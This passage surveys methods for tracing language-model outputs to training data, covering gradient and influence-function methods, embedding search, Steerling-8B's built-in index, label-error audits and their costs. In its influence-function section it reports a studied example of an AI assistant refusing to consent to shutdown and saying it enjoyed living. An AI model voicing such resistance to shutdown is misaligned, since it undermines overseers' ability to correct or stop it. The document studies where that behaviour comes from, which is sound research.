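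Another result matters more for audits, because an auditor usually has only the model's response to start from. In the main experiments, the search started from example answers that came with the datasets. When Jiao and colleagues started from a small model's own harmful responses instead, the gradient methods mostly did no better than a random ordering. On one dataset, the score for LESS fell from 0.724 to 0.006, while a random ordering would have scored about 0.007.

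### Fabricated articles and reworded questions

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested whether a search can find the source of a specific fact. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that don't exist, then trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on them. Since the facts are invented, the models could have learned them only from these articles and the researchers' variants of them.

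Some of the variants are paraphrases, which count as correct sources. Others, called anti-documents, keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method that detects only a shared topic will rank an anti-document about as high as the real source.

The researchers asked each question plainly and in four altered forms. They replaced words with unrelated ones according to a key, wrapped the question in a role-play scenario, surrounded it with irrelevant text, or asked it indirectly. The table shows how often a correct source was among the ten highest-ranked documents, averaged over the nine models. The second column shows the best of eleven text-search methods for each model and form of question.

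| Form of the question | Best of eleven searches | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

The second column overstates how well text search would work in practice, because an auditor would not know in advance which of the eleven methods to use. For Qwen3-8B, the best method on plain questions searched with both the question and the answer, and it found the source 43.1% of the time. On questions with replaced words, the same method found the source 16.6% of the time, while searching with the answer alone found it 43.0% of the time. The replaced words had made the question a misleading search query.

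SteerFuse combines a text search with evidence from inside the model. It averages the model's hidden states over each document, then compares the average with the output layer's vectors for the words of the answer. Combining the two improved on the better one alone by only 2.0 points on average.

The trained ranker did best overall, but the researchers trained it on answers whose sources they already knew and tested it on answers about other articles in the same collection. An auditor would first have to create similar training examples, and might have to do so again for each model. Even this ranker usually failed on indirect questions. The models may have caused some of those failures by answering incorrectly, since a wrong answer may have no source in the articles.

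Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, not proof that it caused the answer.

### Where the methods agree

The choice of method would matter less if different methods chose the same passages. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, by Schoenegger and Roth (2026), compares twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and word matching. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

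They compared the methods' complete rankings and also ran a more lenient test. For each test example, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document in each pair another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word matching paired with separate embedding models. The gradient and embedding rankings were almost uncorrelated.

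Two methods can score high on the pairwise test and still show an auditor different passages. The test fits a new weight for each test example, and this weight can be negative, so one method would predict another perfectly even if it ranked the documents in exactly the reverse order. This might help explain why plain gradients predicted the pairwise choices of influence functions well, although the two methods' complete rankings were almost uncorrelated.

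Schoenegger and Roth read the five documents closest to each selected example to find out what the methods were matching. Word matching often selected documents because they shared the example's prompt template, such as an instruction to adopt a persona. Methods based on gradients, hidden states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about a model's knowledge cutoff. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the assistant gives a standard response instead of solving a task.

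The study did not remove any documents or retrain any models, so it shows how much the methods agree on which examples matter but cannot show which method is right. Their disagreement is also a practical problem because people often narrow down the candidates with a method that needs little compute before applying one that needs much more. If the two methods come from different families, the first may discard the passages that the second would have ranked highest.

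### Influential passages in small and large models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models they had been applied to before were image models with 300 million. The main obstacle was the size of the matrix H in the influence formula. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries. The paper used a method called EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's part with two much smaller matrices, each with a million entries in this example, and a set of corrections. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the usual method and far faster.

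One example was a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. One passage, about the Israeli parliament, argued that a government without a majority had no right to "continue existing".

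For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages shared few words with the conversation but had related themes. The top one was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer asks the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. So word matching may become a worse guide to influence as models grow, because a large model can generalize from passages that share only a theme with its output.

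Even the large models did not generalize across the order of phrases. A passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the prompt and answer. An embedding search might still rank such a passage highly because its subject is the same.

Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, so they probably missed passages with even more influence. The assistant's answer came from a fine-tuned model, but they calculated influence on a pretrained one, which leaves out whatever the assistant learned in fine-tuning. They also used only the weights in the model's feed-forward layers, not those in its attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. In a test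 on a tiny language model, leaving out the attention layers lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 and cut the time per calculation by about a quarter.

### A model with a built-in search

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, comes with an index of its training text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they divided the text into about 11 billion chunks and used a separate embedding model to represent each chunk as a vector of 1,024 numbers. At full precision, these vectors would take up about 45 terabytes. Compression reduces each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the finished index is 808 gigabytes.

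To find the sources of an output, the system runs the output back through Steerling and averages its hidden states. A different model produced the vectors in the index, so a small network converts the average into a vector comparable with them. The system then returns the chunks whose vectors are closest.

Madsen and colleagues tested the index by searching for 1,000 chunks that were already in it. The right chunk was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. This result shows that the compression does little damage, but the test doesn't cover the conversion from Steerling's hidden states, which every real search depends on.

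Steerling also explains its outputs in terms of concepts. Just before predicting a word, the model breaks its hidden state down into contributions from about 33,700 labeled concepts, a larger set of unlabeled ones, and a remainder. Each word's score is exactly the sum of these contributions, much as a k-NN prediction is a sum of votes. Madsen and colleagues state that the training-data scores, by contrast, do not come from the model's own computation. They describe the search as a scalable substitute for measuring influence, not a faithful or causal account.

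Although the search is built into the system, the model does not use the retrieved chunks to produce its output. If the chunks all contain the same error, that is a reason to suspect the training data, but testing that suspicion would still require changing the data and retraining the model.

### Who can run each step

Few developers of commercial models give outsiders access to the training data. An outside auditor who has only a model's weights can compute hidden states and gradients but has no training passages to compare them with. Someone who has the text but not the weights can search it with word matching or a separate embedding model. Testing a suspected cause by retraining requires the text, the weights, the training code and enough computing power.

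The costs below come from Steerling's index and from Jiao and colleagues' search for harmful examples among about 10,000 conversations.

| Method | What it requires | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search with a separate embedding model | Training text | 808 gigabytes for 11 billion chunks |
| Gradient similarity | Text and weights | 8 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | Text and weights | 12 GPU-hours with a 1-billion-parameter model |
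| Retraining | Text, weights and training code | 24 GPU-hours to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model once |

Jiao and colleagues could not run EK-FAC on the 8-billion-parameter model. The other methods are practical for auditing fine-tuning data, but pretraining data is much larger. At 8 GPU-hours per 10,000 examples, calculating gradients for 11 billion chunks would take about 8.8 million GPU-hours, or 1,000 GPUs running for a year. Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation by processing dozens of outputs together, calculating each passage's gradient only once. For some searches, they also used word matching to choose candidates, which could miss passages that share only a theme with the output.

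Developers could make tracing easier by preparing for it before training. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that infer a source afterward from methods that embed detectable markers in the data beforehand. Markers can identify a source more definitively, but only if its data was marked.

### Wrong labels in alignment data

Neighbor-based diagnosis transfers most directly to finding wrong labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited data for teaching models which responses people prefer. One dataset has 160,800 records, each containing two responses to the same conversation and a label for the better one.

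For each record, they found the 15 most similar prompts. They then showed a language model each neighbor as a worked example and measured how it changed the probability of the record's own label:

shift = log P(label of i | neighbor j, record i) − log P(label of i | record i)

If the neighbors' labels make the recorded label much less likely, the records may contradict each other. A large increase can also be suspicious, because it may mean that the model gave the label a low probability before it was given the examples. Song and colleagues flagged both extremes and had a second language model check the flagged records. It confirmed errors in these records about 2.2 times as often as in randomly chosen ones. In another dataset, where people had rated single responses, it confirmed contradictions in 18 of 70 flagged pairs and 4 of 70 control pairs.

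A record's contribution to an ordinary k-NN classifier had practically no correlation with how much the record helped the language model as an example. Neighbors in embedding space were useful for deciding which records to compare, but determining whether those records conflicted required the language model's own predictions.

Scoring the whole preference dataset took 9.7 GPU-hours, while Song and colleagues estimate that measuring each record's value by retraining would take at least 2,600. When they corrected or removed flagged records and retrained the model, it improved slightly. It matched the preference labels in the test set 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more often overall, and 3.1 to 3.5 points more often on test records whose labels they had corrected.

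### Three failures to trace

Memorized errors, where the model repeats a false statement from its training text, are the easiest to trace. If the output and the source use similar words, word matching will probably find the source. In Jiao and colleagues' test of true facts, it found 87% of the supporting sentences. The search may miss the source if the user asked indirectly, but rephrasing the question plainly before searching could help. Deleting the passage may not correct the error if paraphrases of it remain, just as removing one neighbor in k-NN often brings in another with the same label.

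When a model errs because a fact was missing from its training data, a search still returns the closest passages, and these can be misleading. Like an anti-document, a passage can be about the right person but lack the one fact that matters, so an auditor has to read the results and check whether any of them contains it. Word matching works well for this check because facts usually come with distinctive names. But only someone who can search all the training text can conclude that a fact is missing. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of it, so they could not have drawn that conclusion. If the fact is there, the model must have failed to learn it or to use it, as with the invented villagers in the previous section.

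A failure is hardest to trace when the model learned the behavior from many examples. Grosse and colleagues found that a few passages have far more influence than most, but that the total influence is spread over many passages. Suppose, for example, that a million passages affect an output, and that the influence of the passage ranked r is proportional to 1/√r. The top passage then has 1,000 times as much influence as the last one, but the top 100 together account for less than 1% of the total, so removing them would probably change very little.

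For such a behavior, the top passages are more useful as clues to a theme than as a list of causes. An auditor who saw that many of them involve characters pleading to stay alive could search for other passages with that theme, and the developer could then train a model without them. Until that test, the link between the theme and the behavior would be a guess, but comparing the top passages with those for an unrelated output would be an easier first check.
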